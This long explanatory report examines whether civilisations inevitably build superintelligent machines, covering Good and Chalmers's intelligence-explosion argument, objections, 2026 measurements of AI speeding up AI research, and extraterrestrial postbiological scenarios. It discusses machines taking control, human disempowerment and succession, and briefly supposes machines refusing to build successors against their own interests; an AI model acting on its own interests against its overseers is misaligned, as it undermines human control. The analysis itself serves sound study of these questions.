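# Whether civilisations should expect to build machines smarter than themselves, and what humanity could do about it

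## What the question asks and the ideas needed to answer it

Superintelligence is a hypothetical intelligence that greatly outperforms the best humans in virtually all domains. People have argued for more than a century and a half that machines will one day outdo their makers. Many writers on the long-term future now make the stronger claim that any civilisation that keeps developing its technology will eventually build machines more intelligent than its own members. Humanity has to prepare for such machines if this claim is true, but may also be able to choose not to build them if it is false.

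This report's question has three parts, which need different kinds of evidence. The first is whether machines smarter than humans are possible, which is a question for physics, computer science and the study of the brain. The second is whether a civilisation able to build them will do so, which depends on competition, politics and luck as well as engineering. The third is what such a civilisation should choose, which no forecast can settle because the answer depends on what is good, and for whom.

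Whether machines smarter than us are possible, whether anyone will build them, and whether we should approve of that or resign ourselves to it are separate questions. A bronze teapot a mile high is physically possible, but quite likely nobody will ever make one. Everyone now alive will almost certainly die, but doctors don't conclude that they should stop work. The prediction also depends on what people choose. If enough people decide against building the machines, and can enforce the decision, the forecast that somebody will build them will be false.

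Whether such machines are possible is probably the least contested of these matters, although some philosophers deny that any machine could do what a brain does. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) gave the usual argument in a short essay, *Superintelligence*. One physical system, the brain, already has general intelligence, so engineers could in principle work out piece by piece how it operates and reproduce it. He also thought machines could surpass the brain, because an artificial neuron can run a million times faster than a biological one and a copied machine can start with everything its predecessors learned. He was much less sure about timing, and thought nobody was in a position to know whether human-level machines would take a couple of decades or several centuries. He advised giving some credence to each.

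### Butler and Turing

The idea is older than the electronic computer. *Darwin Among the Machines* (1863), by the English writer Samuel Butler, applied the new theory of evolution to machinery. It appeared that June as a letter to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, signed "Cellarius". Butler argued that machines also have ancestors and descendants, and that their usefulness to people drives their evolution as natural selection drives that of animals and plants, but far faster. He concluded that "we are ourselves creating our own successors". Humans would become to the machines what horses and dogs are to humans. He thought this might be quite comfortable, since the machines would still need people to feed and repair them and to help them reproduce.

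Butler wrote that no philosophical mind could doubt the machines' eventual supremacy, then demanded the immediate destruction of every machine. These statements conflict, because destroying the machines would be impossible if their supremacy were certain. The letter is partly a joke, but the same conflict recurs in much more serious writing. Butler saw the difficulty and used it for his last jab, writing that if the machines cannot be destroyed, human servitude has already begun.

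Nine years later Butler published *Erewhon*, a satirical novel that grew out of the letter and imagined a country where the call to arms had succeeded. Some five centuries before the narrator's visit, a treatise had persuaded the Erewhonians to destroy all the inventions of the preceding 271 years. They argued for years over the cut-off date, and much of the argument was about a mangle popular with washerwomen. The treatise's writer feared the speed at which machines were changing, not any existing machine. A rival replied that machines are extra limbs of the human body and that people grow by adding them. The rival lost the argument, and civil war is said to have halved the population.

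Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped to found computer science, took the forecast seriously. In his lecture *Intelligent machinery, a heretical theory* (1951), he reasoned that thinking machines would not die and could improve their thinking by talking to one another. He concluded that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage, in the way *Erewhon* describes.

### Human-level AI and superintelligence

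Human-level AI, which many writers call artificial general intelligence or AGI, is a machine that can do roughly all the intellectual work a human can. Writers disagree about which human. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses the average person. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a well-educated adult and scores AI systems against that standard with adapted psychological tests covering ten areas of cognition. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 scored 57 per cent. Both models are now old, and their totals matter less than how uneven their results were. They did well on tests that drew on knowledge and very badly at storing long-term memories. Such a machine can beat every human at one task and fail at another that any adult manages, so there may be no single day when AI "reaches human level". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026),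 a review of the field, lists other definitions based on economic impact or on how independently a system can act. Two forecasters who give different dates may therefore be predicting different events.

The definition of superintelligence at the head of this section comes from Bostrom and is more or less standard. *AI as IA* (2025) notes that he deliberately left open how a superintelligence works and whether it is conscious. The words "virtually all domains" exclude programs such as AlphaGo, which outplays every human at the board game Go but can do nothing else. Chalmers pictures a superintelligence as at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

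*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), defines superintelligence more concretely, as a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. The definition includes a date because people with unlimited technology could match any superintelligence by building one and asking it for the answer.

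"Smarter than humans" thus covers everything from a machine slightly better than one clever person to a machine that outperforms an entire research field. Defining these levels does not show that machines will progress from one level to the next, as *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) points out about its own list of definitions.

As of December 2026, AI contributes at the highest level in some fields but does not match people in every field. On 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge, who works for the AI company Anthropic, announced that he had used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof runs to about 17 million lines of code, and two organisations that specialise in computer-checked mathematics endorsed it the next day, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of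 the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). Alpöge guided the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. That division of labour is still common. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) observed that human researchers set the agenda and made sense of the results in that month's discoveries. Genewein and colleagues judge current models superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough to count as human-level AI. Croxton's *‘I was seriously wrong’* (2026) reports that some experts nonetheless think superintelligence could arrive as soon as 2027.

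### The technological completion conjecture

In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) gave a careful version of the belief that machines smarter than humans will be built and only the date is uncertain. He called it the Technological Completion Conjecture. "If scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", he wrote, humanity will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". He counted a technology as possible if it is consistent with physical laws and material constraints.

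Bostrom thinks the route matters less than it seems to. Funders can speed up one technology and withhold money from another, but as instruments improve and understanding spreads, the neglected technology eventually becomes so easy that a tiny effort is enough to finish it. Or researchers reach the same capability another way. This doesn't require history to follow a fixed course. Bostrom allows that if human history were rerun, the Industrial Revolution might have happened at another time and place, or inventions might have accumulated slowly instead.

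The conjecture applies only if technological development does not stop. Extinction would stop it, and so might a collapse from which civilisation never properly recovered. Anyone who thinks such an end likely can accept the conjecture and still doubt that humanity will ever build a superintelligence. Looser versions also broaden the claim itself. EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture*, an entry in an online reference work, extends it to every capability that the laws of physics allow, whereas Bostrom included only important basic ones.

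He saw two ways the conjecture could be false even if the condition were met. Some capability might be physically possible but so difficult that endless effort would never achieve it. Or people might never develop a feasible technology, even as the rest of science continued. A permanent ban on superintelligence, with medicine and physics carrying on as before, would be an example of the second. Whether anyone could sustain such a ban is a hard practical question because, as his reasoning suggests, enforcement would have to grow stricter over the decades if each general advance made superintelligence easier to build.

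Bostrom adds that obtaining a capability does not mean that anyone will use it. A state can know how to make a weapon and make none. Restraint may be harder with superintelligence, since only one of many potential builders would need to go ahead, but people could still choose not to build it. The conjecture itself is purely predictive, and the evidence for it is weaker than its confident tone suggests. That evidence comes mainly from a single species, whose useful knowledge has accumulated over generations, with long periods in which hardly anything seemed to change.

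### Four outcomes and five courses of action

Chalmers sees four possible outcomes for humans if somebody builds machines smarter than us. Under extinction, no humans are left. Under isolation, humans live on with little or no contact with the machines, perhaps because one side lives in a virtual world. Under inferiority, humans share a world with the machines as the lesser party. Under integration, humans become superintelligent themselves.

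He prefers integration. He sees isolation as a kind of cultural and technological isolationism that ignores progress elsewhere. He thinks inferiority may be unworkable, because the machines will almost certainly run enormously faster than people, and that it could rob human lives of significance. He finds it somewhat more acceptable if the machines value human happiness above everything else, but he would still much rather be their peer. He thinks integration will probably require people to give up their biological brains entirely if they are to keep up in the long run.

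These are outcomes, and what people argue over is mostly actions. The main proposals fall into five groups.

| Course of action | What humanity does | Outcome it aims at or accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Not building | Bans, pauses or caps the development of superintelligence | None of the four, since all of them presuppose the machines |
| Enhancement | Raises human intelligence biologically, joins brains to computers, or copies brains into software | Integration, if humans keep pace |
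| Coexistence | Shares the world with the machines under common laws and trade | Inferiority in ability, with protected standing; isolation if the two sides keep apart |
| Handover | Deliberately transfers final decisions about the future to AI while humans live on | Inferiority by consent |
| Succession | Lets machines replace humanity as the bearers of civilisation | Extinction, or isolation or inferiority for the humans who remain |

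Some cases don't fit neatly into one category. Parents who select embryos for intelligence would produce cleverer humans without merging anyone with a machine, and they might do it long before superintelligence exists. Copying brains into software could count as either enhancement or succession. If every human became a program, whether humanity had improved itself or died out would depend on whether a copy of a person is still that person. People could also reach an outcome they never chose. An attempt at coexistence could end in extinction, or humans could drift into inferiority as institutions stop depending on their work and consent, a process called gradual disempowerment.

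### Whose interests count

Chalmers calls extinction obviously undesirable "from a self-interested standpoint". The qualification matters because how good or bad an outcome is depends partly on whether we count only the people who will exist whatever we choose, or also those who would exist only because of our choice.

Suppose a hundred people on an island must choose between two plans. Under the first, they have no children and each lives to eighty. Under the second, each lives to seventy-nine, and a thousand more people come after them and live good lives of eighty years. On the person-affecting view, what matters is how a choice affects people who will exist either way, so the childless plan is better. Each islander gains a year of life, and the thousand lose nothing because they never exist. On the impersonal view, people who would exist only because of the choice count too, so the childless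 plan is worse, since it adds a hundred years of life but gives up eighty thousand. Many people are drawn to both views to some degree.

The person-affecting view covers a child who will be born next year whatever anyone decides, and it implies that any catastrophe that kills the people now living is bad. It leaves out the further loss of all the generations who would have followed, which on the impersonal view can be a much larger part of the total loss.

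The two views also disagree about succession, the replacement of humanity by machines. On the impersonal view, billions of flourishing machines could count in favour of it, provided the machines have moral status, meaning that they matter morally for their own sake. On the person-affecting view, the machines' future happiness is no reason to create them. Someone who holds this view may still badly want the machines because they might cure a parent whom no human doctor can.

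## The argument that human-level machines lead to superhuman ones

All four outcomes that Chalmers describes require machines far more intelligent than people, but a civilisation might build a machine as capable as its own engineers and then get no further. The main reason to expect further progress is that designing machines is itself intellectual work, so a machine that does such work better than people should also design better machines than people can.

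### Good's ultraintelligent machine

The British mathematician I. J. Good, who had been a statistician on Turing's wartime code-breaking team, made this argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than any human could. Good wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind, so the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

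People who quote that line often leave out its final condition, that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good still wanted someone to build it soon because, as he wrote at the start of the paper, he believed that human survival depended on it.

Good started from a machine that already far surpasses everyone at everything. He did not show that a machine only slightly better than its makers would start the process, or that each improvement would be as large as the one before.

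### Chalmers's version

Chalmers restated the argument so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which step fails. He writes AI for a machine of at least human level, AI+ for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ for superintelligence. His premises come to this:

1. Equivalence: absent defeaters, there will be AI within centuries.
2. Extension: absent defeaters, AI will lead to AI+ within decades.
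3. Amplification: absent defeaters, AI+ will lead to AI++ within decades.

If all three are true, superintelligence will arrive within a few centuries unless a defeater intervenes. Chalmers chose long periods to be safe. Good had expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky predicted in 1996 that the explosion would come by 2021, an estimate he later dropped. In 2010 Chalmers said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, and put the chance of it before 2100 at somewhat over half. He thought the bottleneck was software, and that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms.

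A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to build the machines. The definition has to be narrow. If every possible obstacle counted, the argument would prove only that superintelligence will come unless something prevents it, which nobody disputes. Chalmers's conclusion is stronger because it rules out the possibility that humans or machines keep trying to build superintelligence but lack the ability.

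Chalmers measures intelligence purely by behaviour. The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block have argued that a machine could behave exactly like a person and still lack a mind. Chalmers disagrees with them, but his argument doesn't depend on who is right, since a machine that produced superintelligent results would transform the world whether or not it understood anything.

### Why human-level machines look possible

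Chalmers gives two arguments for the equivalence premise. One, the emulation argument, resembles Bostrom's point that engineers could in principle reproduce what the brain does. If the brain is a machine, meaning a system of parts that interact according to laws, people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its general patterns of behaviour. The simulation would then be as intelligent as a human. Scanning and simulating a whole brain may be extremely hard, but the premise would still hold if it took centuries.

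The evolutionary argument is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. Chalmers concedes that evolution may have needed enormous luck, or a history too complicated for anyone to duplicate. Luck is hard to rule out, because any species able to wonder about it must live on a planet where evolution produced intelligence, however rarely that happens.

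Neither argument requires engineers to copy a brain or rerun evolution. Chalmers also listed machine learning, in which a system improves by training on examples, as a possible method, and companies use it to make today's leading models. Progress in machine learning since 2010 supports the equivalence premise more directly than either of his arguments, though the premise is still a prediction because the models' abilities remain so uneven.

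### Why the human level is unlikely to be a ceiling

Chalmers calls a method of making intelligent systems extendible if people can easily improve the method to make more intelligent systems. The extension premise depends on such a method. Biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence but isn't obviously extendible, since, as Chalmers points out, getting better at it would not make our children geniuses. Brain emulation has a similar limit, since a perfect copy of a brain is only as clever as the original. Emulations could still help if they ran on fast hardware and looked for other methods.

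Programming, machine learning and artificial evolution do seem extendible. Engineers can almost always improve a program, and they can give a learning system a better algorithm or longer training. Chalmers thinks that if human-level AI is possible at all, some extendible method will probably produce it. Anyone who rejects this argument would have to hold that humans are already close to the highest possible intelligence, or that our ability to create intelligence stops exactly at our own level. Either would be quite a coincidence, since evolution reached human intelligence only recently and no known law of physics sets a limit there.

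The brain's physical limits also suggest that there is a good deal of room above it:

- *Signal speed.* The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 120 metres a second. Light in an optical fibre covers about 200,000 kilometres in that time, which is more than a million times faster. Neurons rarely fire more than a few hundred times a second, whereas computer chips run through billions of cycles.
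- *Size.* A human brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms and runs on roughly 20 watts. It has to fit inside a skull that can pass through a birth canal. A large data centre draws 100 megawatts or more, enough to power five million brains. A nerve signal needs about a thousandth of a second to cross 12 centimetres of brain, and light in a fibre travels 200 kilometres in the same time. A computer the size of a city could therefore pass signals from one side to the other as quickly as a brain does.
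- *Copying.* Training a human scientist takes more than twenty years, and the next scientist has to start again from nothing. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. A connection that carries ten gigabits a second can copy it in under half an hour.

These figures don't translate directly into intelligence. A chip does less in one cycle than a neuron, with its thousands of connections, does in one firing, and the brain does a lot with its 20 watts. Chalmers doesn't count a gain in speed as a gain in intelligence. But even a machine no cleverer than a good scientist would be something new if it ran a thousand times faster and could work alongside a million copies of itself.

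### From slightly superhuman to superintelligent

The amplification premise is Good's argument in a more exact form. Call the first AI+ AI₁ and its creator AI₀, and let δ be the ratio of AI₁'s intelligence to AI₀'s. Chalmers assumes a "proportionality thesis", that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. The best system AI₁ can design is then at least δ times as intelligent as the best AI₀ could design. AI₁ can therefore make an AI₂ at least δ times as intelligent as itself, AI₂ can make AI₃, and so on for as long as the thesis holds.

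The argument does not require machines to keep building smarter machines for ever. If superintelligence means a hundred times human intelligence, and each generation is δ times as intelligent as the last, reaching it takes log 100 / log δ generations. That is seven generations if intelligence doubles each time, and 49 if it rises by only 10 per cent.

An obvious worry is that nobody knows what "a hundred times human intelligence" would mean. Chalmers admits that the argument can succeed on one scale of intelligence and fail on another, since a logarithmic scale turns a run of doublings into a run of equal steps. He therefore gives a second version that doesn't use the word intelligence. It requires an ability that amplifies itself, perhaps programming, so that systems with more of it can make systems with still more. It also requires that ability to correlate with others that people care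 about, such as the ability to do science. The correlation can be loose, because a brilliant programmer with no scientific talent might still write a program that has some.

The proportionality thesis is the weakest point in the argument, as Chalmers recognises. If a 10 per cent gain in intelligence allowed a gain of only 5 per cent in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on, the machines would never be more than about 21 per cent more intelligent than the system they started from. Chalmers doubts that returns fall like this. Even among humans, he says, the fairly small gap in ability between Turing and an average person made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing of importance. That is suggestive, but one comparison between humans can't establish how returns behave far above the human range.

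### A worked example

Whether an explosion happens quickly depends on how much each generation speeds up research and how much harder the next improvement is to find. To use invented numbers, suppose each generation of machines does research twice as fast as the one before, each new generation takes *d* times as much work to design as the last, and the first step takes 12 months. Each step then takes *d*/2 times as long as the one before, so step *n* takes 12 × (*d*/2)ⁿ⁻¹ months.

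| | *d* = 1.5 | *d* = 2 | *d* = 2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Step 2 | 9 months | 12 months | 13.2 months |
| Step 3 | 6.8 months | 12 months | 14.5 months |
| Step 10 | 0.9 months | 12 months | 28.3 months |
| First ten steps together | 45 months | 120 months | 191 months |

With *d* = 1.5, each step takes three quarters as long as the last, so the total time approaches 12 / (1 − 0.75) = 48 months as steps are added. Taken literally, this means infinitely many generations in four years, which is impossible because energy, materials or the speed of light would stop the process at some point, though possibly far above human ability. With *d* = 2.2, each step takes 10 per cent longer than the last and there is no explosion. The machines' research still becomes about a thousand times faster over the ten steps, but this takes 16 years, which might give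 people time to react.

Small differences in *d* therefore matter a lot, and nobody knows its value. It could also change, for instance if researchers used up the easy ideas first. Yudkowsky's 1996 forecast corresponds to *d* = 1. Chalmers quotes Yudkowsky's reasoning that if computing speed doubles after every two years of work, and machines do that work, then the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on.

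### Arguments that machines cannot do it

Some critics think the argument fails at the first step, because no machine could match a human mind. The oldest of their arguments uses a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. For any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic and whose rules a computer could apply, there is a true statement that the system cannot prove. In 1961 the philosopher J. R. Lucas argued that a human mathematician can see that this statement is true. Since a computer amounts to a formal system, Lucas concluded that the human mind is not a computer. The physicist Roger Penrose developed a similar argument and suggested that the brain uses quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce.

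The usual reply is that the mathematician knows only that the statement is true if the system is consistent, and nobody can know whether a system as complicated as a human mind is consistent. Chalmers adds that the argument would not rule out artificial intelligence even if it worked. Penrose accepts that the brain is a physical mechanism, and if it uses unusual quantum processes, engineers could in principle build a device that uses them too. The case for superintelligence doesn't require it to run on an ordinary computer. Chalmers thinks the critic would do better to claim that something non-physical affects the brain and that nobody can copy it. He sees little evidence for this, but doesn't consider the question entirely settled.

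In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith argue that a computer could never reproduce human intelligence. They describe the brain as a complex system that keeps changing how it works and responds to a context nobody can fully specify. They argue that mathematics can't describe such systems well enough to predict them, and that a computer can only run mathematical models.

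This seems to confuse predicting a brain with matching what it can do. A weather simulation diverges from the actual weather within a couple of weeks, but it keeps producing realistic weather. Similarly, an emulation of someone's brain could soon diverge from what that person would have done and still be just as intelligent. AI also doesn't have to model a brain. Landgrebe and Smith argued in one chapter that machines will not master human language. Chatbots not based on a theory of the brain now hold long conversations on almost any subject, although that may still fall short of the mastery they had in mind.

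In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and colleagues accept that thinking might be a form of computation, but deny that anyone could find the right program by machine learning. They imagine engineers who have a perfect learning method and as many examples of human behaviour as they want, and who need only produce a program that behaves in a human-like way noticeably more often than chance. They prove that this task is intractable, meaning that the computing time it needs grows explosively with the size of the problem. A fast general method for this task would also solve a large family of problems that computer scientists believe have no fast solution.

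The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy replied that the proof allows the examples to follow practically any pattern, including patterns contrived to be as hard as possible to learn. Human behaviour has its own regularities, and a learning system can be well suited to them. Many problems that are intractable in the worst case are routinely solved in practice. The theorem shows that no method can quickly learn every conceivable pattern of behaviour. It would rule out human-level AI only if human behaviour were among the hard patterns, which nobody has shown.

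### What could stop the process

Chalmers takes the practical obstacles more seriously than the impossibility arguments. Feedback loops in nature usually run out of some resource, and a shortage of energy or money could halt an intelligence explosion, though he expects foreseeable supplies to last for many generations of machines. A world war could end technological progress before anyone built AI. Programming ability might also explode while the ability to solve scientific or social problems barely improved.

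He thinks the most likely defeaters are motivational, meaning that someone able to take the next step decides not to, or stops others from taking it. People might lose interest in the project as it came closer to succeeding, or governments might forbid it. The machines might also refuse, because a machine clever enough to design its successor might see that the successor would not serve its interests.

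When Chalmers discussed this with cadets and staff at West Point, the American military academy, the consensus was that the United States would not try to prevent such machines, because a foreign power might then build them first. Others have noted that a single machine with a strong goal of creating a more intelligent one could be enough to set off the explosion. Chalmers replies that this holds only if the machine is the first AI+, since any existing AI+ systems could restrain it. He concluded that an explosion is a possibility to take very seriously, and that it is "far from obvious" that anything will prevent it.

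### The evidence of late 2026

For decades nobody could test this argument. AI now does a growing share of the research that produces better AI, so people can look for this feedback. Several published their findings in November 2026.

The most detailed study is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Staff from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. They examined internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about fifteen employees. As Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports, METR measured progress with an index that combines results from many tests. Since October 2025 this index had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed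 that AI caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

The estimate is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the tests are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Most of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear right answers, so it doesn't rule out the possibility Chalmers raised, that abilities close to programming advance quickly while others lag. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative before publication, on the grounds that it could help competitors. Outsiders therefore can't check how much of the acceleration AI itself caused, which matters most for Good's argument. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR observed no bottleneck or steeply diminishing returns that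 would prevent further acceleration, but adds that Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks too.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out what doubling the pace of AI progress would imply. She works at METR but took no part in the study. A model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it and on the efficiency of its algorithms. If computing power keeps growing at its old pace, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast to double overall progress, and she allows for a speed-up of two to three times. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery grows only with the square root of the work, so researchers would need to do four to nine times as much work.

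Even that is not enough to keep up the new pace, since faster research uses up the easy ideas faster. Cotra roughly estimates that AI must by now make each researcher about ten times as fast, and she notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about twelve. If the acceleration keeps compounding, she writes, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Whether it will keep compounding is very uncertain. In the terms of the worked example, METR has measured something like one step. We can't tell from that whether *d* is above or below 2, because the answer depends on whether the next doubling takes more or less time than this one.

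Anthropic meets its formal threshold for this kind of acceleration if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much. On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

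OpenAI, one of Anthropic's main rivals, published figures that suggest the same thing. They measure how well 13 of its models predict text from the company's own code after pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the models' error fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. However, larger training runs or a few lucky ideas could also have caused this acceleration.

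By contrast, Google DeepMind's October safety report on a new model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found no significant acceleration of the company's AI research as a whole. AI had automated some of the work, but about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. The company's own capability index had risen at a steady rate, and the company attributed the new model's unusually high score to more compute and investment.

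A month later the company's AI chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two statements don't quite contradict each other, because Kavukcuoglu was describing AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, and a laboratory could rely heavily on such help while its overall progress stayed on trend. If ideas are getting harder to find, it might need the help just to stay on trend. The companies also measure different things, so Anthropic may be further along or may only appear to be.

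How far the feedback can go also depends on how much progress comes from software, because a machine can write a better algorithm in an afternoon, while a new chip factory takes years to build. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote that better algorithms have been the main source of capability gains in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and outside estimates had usually been too high. This makes a software-driven explosion more plausible than it would be if progress came mainly from bigger computers. But Kaplan also calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, and a shortage could slow even very clever machines if they had to wait for their experiments.

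A further complication is that some algorithms bring large gains only at large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a technique that makes small training runs 1.1 times as efficient and very large ones 4 times. Some apparent software progress would then depend on growing compute, and would disappear if machines had to improve themselves on a fixed stock of chips. Davidson thinks the effect is probably small, based on his guess about how companies measure their progress, and asks them to publish the data that would settle the question.

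Informed people still draw different conclusions from all this. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, but he also says in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) that current models lack basic abilities to learn, which makes them less productive at real jobs. On 27 November he published a debate between the AI researchers Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil. According to his summary in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), they differed mainly over how likely an intelligence explosion is to produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50 per cent and expects superintelligence in 2027. Erdil put it at about 20 per cent, and his median date for the full automation of work is 2040. Neither thought the gap between their probabilities was very large, and they agreed that even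 the lower one is high enough that the world needs a plan.

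## Whether other civilisations would build machine successors

METR's measurements and the forecasters' disagreements concern only humanity, but the claim that any civilisation will build machines smarter than itself is much broader. Much of the writing about it comes from people interested in the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI), who want to know what to look for.

### Dick's postbiological universe

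The historian of science Steven Dick (2003), in *Bringing Culture to Cosmos*, argued that we may live in a "postbiological universe", where most intelligence has moved from biology to AI. He starts from the age of the oldest Sun-like stars, which formed about 12.5 billion years ago. Intelligence took roughly five billion years to evolve on Earth. At that pace, the first intelligent beings could have appeared 7.5 billion years ago, or four to five billion years ago in our own galaxy.

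Dick admits that we know almost nothing about how long civilisations last. Humanity is our only example, and it shows only that a civilisation can survive for about a century after inventing radio. But he thinks a civilisation that learned to deal with asteroids, or settled in space, could last for billions of years.

Dick thinks culture determines what a civilisation becomes after its first few centuries, because culture changes far faster than biology. His Intelligence Principle holds that cultures evolve mainly because of the drive to preserve and improve knowledge and intelligence, and that "to the extent intelligence can be improved, it will be improved". He expects a civilisation to pass through a mixed stage of humans and machines, or their alien equivalents, between 100 and 1,000 years after it invents computers. After that, he thinks it will almost certainly be postbiological. If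 the biological stage lasts about a thousand years and civilisations last a billion, only one civilisation in a million is biological at any given time.

That figure depends heavily on the assumed lifespan of a billion years. If civilisations typically lasted ten thousand years, one in ten would be biological. But most civilisations in existence could be machines even if very few civilisations ever build them. If only one in a thousand turned into machines that lasted a billion years, and all the others died out after a thousand years, machine civilisations would still outnumber biological ones by a thousand to one because they would last so much longer.

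The result would change if some civilisations lasted just as long without becoming machines. If one in a thousand did, the same share as become machines, half of the old civilisations would be biological. Dick needs the Intelligence Principle to rule these out.

### A law, a tendency or an assumption

Dick argues for the principle on Darwinian grounds. Greater intelligence allowed *Homo sapiens* to outcompete other human species, and he expects the same in cultural evolution, so a society that could raise its intelligence and didn't would be taking a serious risk. He acknowledges that people may object on moral grounds, as the political theorist Francis Fukuyama did to biotechnology, but thinks such objections may lose their force over the centuries. Dick's claim that people will use a capability goes further than Bostrom's completion conjecture, which is only that they will obtain it.

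Dick's principle is an extrapolation from present trends, not a law like gravity. He says that nobody has a widely accepted theory of how cultures evolve, and that we can't predict even how our own will.

The principle is more plausible as a tendency among rivals. If two states compete and one builds smarter machines, the other has a strong reason to follow, which is why the cadets at West Point thought the United States would not hold back. But a civilisation with a single government and no neighbours within reach could choose not to build the machines without falling behind a rival. The principle also doesn't require the improved intelligence to be artificial. Dick thinks the structure of the brain would limit genetic engineering, but that is a further claim about biology, perhaps only human biology.

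The idea that every civilisation would build machine successors is an assumption. The SETI Institute, which searches for signs of alien intelligence, describes humans as engineering their own successors, then draws conclusions about aliens by explicitly "assuming that something similar happens to other technological societies".

The astronomer Milan Ćirković doubts that machines would be the last stage. In *Post-postbiological evolution?* (2018), he argues that in many scenarios the trend would eventually reverse, and culture would merge back into nature until nobody could distinguish its products from the natural environment. Dick allows that something might follow AI, but his calculation gives machines all of a civilisation's time after the first thousand years or so, which is unjustified if the machine stage is also temporary.

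Ćirković's earlier essay *Permanence* examines a bleaker idea from Karl Schroeder's 2002 novel of the same name, in which every starfaring species eventually gives way to descendants that have no need for tools or culture. Natural selection preserves a trait only while it helps its owners. Conscious thought helps a species cope with unfamiliar problems, but a species that has mastered something does it by instinct, the way people walk. One of Schroeder's characters imagines humans moving into a crocodile swamp with elaborate equipment. Sooner or later a war or a breakdown ruins the equipment, and the crocodiles take over again because they only have to swim and eat.

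Ćirković does not endorse this argument and sees clear flaws in it, but it starts from the same Darwinian premise as Dick's principle. Dick doesn't explain why intelligence should keep its advantage for a billion years. Machines might escape Schroeder's trap if they designed their own successors, since natural selection would no longer decide which traits survived.

### What the evolutionary record can show

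There may be very few civilisations, since evolution may have needed the enormous luck that Chalmers conceded. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) compare a scenario in which most planets with life also develop human-level intelligence with one in which only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ does. In both, every civilisation that evolves will find that evolution succeeded on its own planet. They call this an observation selection effect.

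Philosophers disagree about how to reason in this situation. Shulman and Bostrom explain the two main approaches with a coin toss. God creates ten people in numbered rooms if the coin lands heads, and a thousand if it lands tails. You wake up and find you are in one of the first ten rooms.

- *The Self-Sampling Assumption* tells you to reason as if you were a random member of some group of observers, such as everyone in the rooms. Before you see your room number, heads and tails are equally likely. Afterwards, heads has a probability of 100/101, because everyone would have a low number after heads but only one person in a hundred after tails.
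- *The Self-Indication Assumption* adds that your existence is itself evidence for a world with many observers. Tails is then a hundred times as likely as heads before you see the number, and the two are equally likely afterwards.

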